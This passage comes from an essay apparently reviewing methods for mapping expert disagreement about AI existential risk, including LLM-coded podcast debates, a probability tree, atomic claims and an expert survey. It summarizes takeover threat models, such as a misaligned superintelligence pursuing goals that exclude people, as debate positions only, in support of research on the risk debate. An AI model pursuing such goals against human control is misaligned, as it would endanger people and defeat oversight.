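| Relationships | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

In all three debates, speakers contradicted one another more often about causes than expected from the mix of premises, and less often about facts. In the debate about jobs, they disagreed most often about forecasts, arguing over whether new work would replace the old, as it has before. Values seemed to matter more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, for example, thinks AI companions can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute this but thinks human contact is better. But that debate was small, and the excess of disagreements about values wasn't statistically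 significant.

The low figures for facts may understate how much the two sides disagree about them, because the method records a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing. If one guest cites a study of job losses and another cites a study of new jobs, neither has contradicted the other, although each might reject the other's study.

The labels also depend on judgement. The models classify the disagreement about well-behaved and rogue AI systems as causal and the disagreement about countermeasures as factual, although both contrast the same statement by Yampolskiy with LeCun's views. When both models found a disagreement about existential risk, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time. This agreement is high enough to support the broad pattern but not small differences between debates.

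Timing is another complication. The jobs example compares Sam Altman in episode 367 with Ray Dalio in episode 54, and progress in AI between those episodes could account for some of their disagreement.

### Grouping the podcast arguments

Koçak and colleagues had the models group arguments that relied on the same mechanism to find out which causal stories are common. The grouping produced 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic mechanisms for existential risk. The most common pessimistic mechanism, used in 14 arguments from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Optimists replied that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon (10 arguments from 10 speakers), or that AI lacks the drives of evolved creatures because people design it (6 arguments).

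The researchers then matched the two sides' mechanisms by hand and summed up the debate as design against emergence, a disagreement about whether AI is a product its makers can control or a process whose results they can't foresee. The summary is helpful, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and another team might have organised the same mechanisms around how fast AI will advance.

Some grouped mechanisms also combine alternatives. In one, AI gains go to "a few or advantaged groups" and access to new jobs is unequal "by education, region, or nation". A speaker listed under it may have mentioned only one of these alternatives. The number of speakers is therefore a count of those who made a similar argument, not of those who stated every step.

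### What the podcast study checked

Two trained doctoral students tested the extraction. They extracted arguments from 30 summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the first round, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments and reported that the models had missed some. Koçak and colleagues repeated the review with new output in June 2026. This time the students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented.

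This is good evidence that the models extract arguments faithfully from a summary, but language models also wrote the summaries. If a summary left out "I think" or a condition, the students could not have noticed. The students also judged finished coding, as the participants in Coutts's workshop did. Comparing the students' own extractions with the models' would be more informative, but the paper reports no score for such a comparison.

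The human check covered only the extraction stage. For the comparison of speakers, which produced the main findings, the paper reports how often the models agreed. On existential risk, both DeepSeek and Claude found about 74% of the disagreements, and they placed about 60% in exactly the same premises. GPT-4.1 read both models' answers before deciding, so some of the agreement with its decision results from the procedure itself. This stage also needs a blind human check against the original interviews.

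### A tree for people to fill in

Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents a map from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project that needs no text at all. The team designed a tree of possibilities and put it on a website where people enter their own probabilities. At each branch, the tree divides possible futures in two and applies a basic rule of probability:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

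Here E is the feared event, and A is one of the two groups of futures. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that AI is making an existential catastrophe more likely. The user puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if that is true and 5% if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%.

The first question in the tree is whether AI makes the danger worse. Later questions are whether most of the danger comes from a single AI system, whether that system has an internal model of the danger, and whether it expects the danger to occur. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so people with very different views can use the same tree. Herrington reports that building the tree also changed the team's thinking, since they had previously overlooked powerful, well-meaning AI systems that make mistakes.

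The website finds cruxes by replacing one person's answers with another's, one at a time. In Herrington's example, one person thinks a world with several powerful AI systems has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and another thinks it has a 15% risk. If the first person accepted 15%, their overall estimate would rise by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that they see about a 44% chance of being in such a world (2.2 / 5). Agreeing on one question can also widen the gap between two people's overall estimates, for example if the person who is more pessimistic overall is less worried about that question.

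The method can find a crux only if the tree contains it. One reader objected that the tree leaves out how fast AI will advance, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another said their estimate depended mainly on whether countries would agree to a strong ban treaty. Both readers doubted that it matters whether an AI system understands the danger. According to a reply, the tree includes that question because it also has to cover simple systems, such as one that detects missiles.

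The objections are reasonable if the goal is to resolve disagreements about policy. LeCun and Yampolskiy could enter a probability for every branch without mentioning gradual progress or second chances, which the podcast study found to be the source of their dispute. The tree also has no arrows from policies to outcomes, so it can't show whether a person thinks licensing would help.

The website includes preset probabilities for prominent people, which a language model estimated from their public statements. Herrington warns that these people haven't endorsed the numbers, so comparing two people shows only where the model's estimates for them differ. Even an overall estimate can vary with the source. Herrington puts Yampolskiy's estimate of extinction at more than 99.99%, while the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* puts his estimate of existential catastrophe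 at 99%, which leaves more than 100 times as much chance of avoiding the outcome.

### How finely to divide a claim

The tree has only a few questions, whereas a 2026 proposal for comparing published scenarios of the AI future goes to the other extreme. Mappers would break every statement into atomic claims, dividing each one until a reader could not accept one part and reject another. For example, "inspections will keep AI safe" might become the claims that inspectors can recognise a dangerous system, that they have the power to stop its release, and that developers won't hide it from them.

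Dividing a broad label into smaller claims should reveal some cruxes that the label would obscure. Two people may agree that inspectors can recognise a dangerous system but disagree about whether developers will hide it. However, each division also adds a risk that the coder will attribute a claim to an author who never considered it. The mapper also has to keep the smaller claims apart. One sample map accompanying the proposal separates two scenarios by whether defensive AI will become stronger than offensive AI, but then explains the split by how fast people will adopt AI. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

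The proposal also calls for claims that later events can settle. For example, "AI can replace most workers" might become a prediction about how many tasks on a named test an AI system will complete by 2030. Forecasters need that precision, but someone who made the original claim might reject the prediction, perhaps because the test leaves out the hardest parts of a job. The map should keep both versions and record who stated which.

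### Does asking people directly give the same divisions?

In Severin Field's survey, experts rated nine statements, and their ratings showed two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. Koçak and colleagues found similar views in the podcast. Survey respondents who thought AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that we could simply switch it off and that others overstate the risk. On the podcast, optimists argued that designed systems lack dangerous drives, while pessimists warned of systems with goals of their own.

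So goals and control are central to the disagreement in both studies, but neither study is good evidence that experts divide into two camps. Koçak and colleagues sorted conclusions into optimistic, neutral and pessimistic ones, then compared only the optimists with the pessimists, which guaranteed two sides. Field found groups of correlated statements but didn't report how many people belonged to each. The survey figures suggest that many belonged to neither. 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements, although Field assigns the first to the "tool" view and the second to the "agent" view.

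The survey's free-text answers also include views that don't fit either description. One respondent thought the most pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. Another worried about slow harm to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. People with these views could see AI as a tool and still consider it very dangerous.

The number of groups depends partly on the method. In one exploratory analysis, a language model summarised the views of about 740 Twitter accounts and sorted them into five groups. The groups included people who want safer development through better institutions, people who want to stop building superintelligence, and people who think that openly shared models are safer. Field's nine statements didn't mention open models or stronger institutions, so the survey couldn't have found groups based on those topics. The Twitter analysis started with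 about 50 hand-picked accounts, so its five groups may not represent AI experts in general either.

The same analysts used GPT-5 to compare posts about AI on Bluesky and Truth Social, which they treated as stand-ins for the political left and right. They noticed that a post cited for a claim sometimes meant the opposite because its author was joking. A survey largely avoids this problem, although it can't ensure that everyone reads a statement the same way.

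The survey depends partly on text analysis. Field had Claude extract common objections from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into the survey's statements. The interviewer had first presented standard arguments for existential risk, so the objections are replies to those arguments. This may be one reason they resemble the disputes on the podcast.

Each method also finds things the other misses. Everyone who completes a survey has responded to every statement, so a researcher can measure agreement that an interview might never reveal. For example, 57% of the experts agreed that some AI systems may deserve moral concern, and this belief had little connection with their views on risk. But the survey doesn't record reasons. Someone who thinks we can switch AI off because it has no goals of its own would give the same answer as someone who thinks engineers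 will build reliable switches. A researcher would need an interview or an essay to know which causal link to draw.

Sampling could also explain some of the differences. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded. Two-thirds of the sample were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers. The podcast's host chose its guests, who are well-known people. To compare the methods fairly, a researcher would have to use both on the same people. Each expert could explain their view of AI risk in an interview and then rate a list of statements. Coders would map the interviews without seeing the ratings, and the researcher would check whether people with similar maps gave similar ratings.
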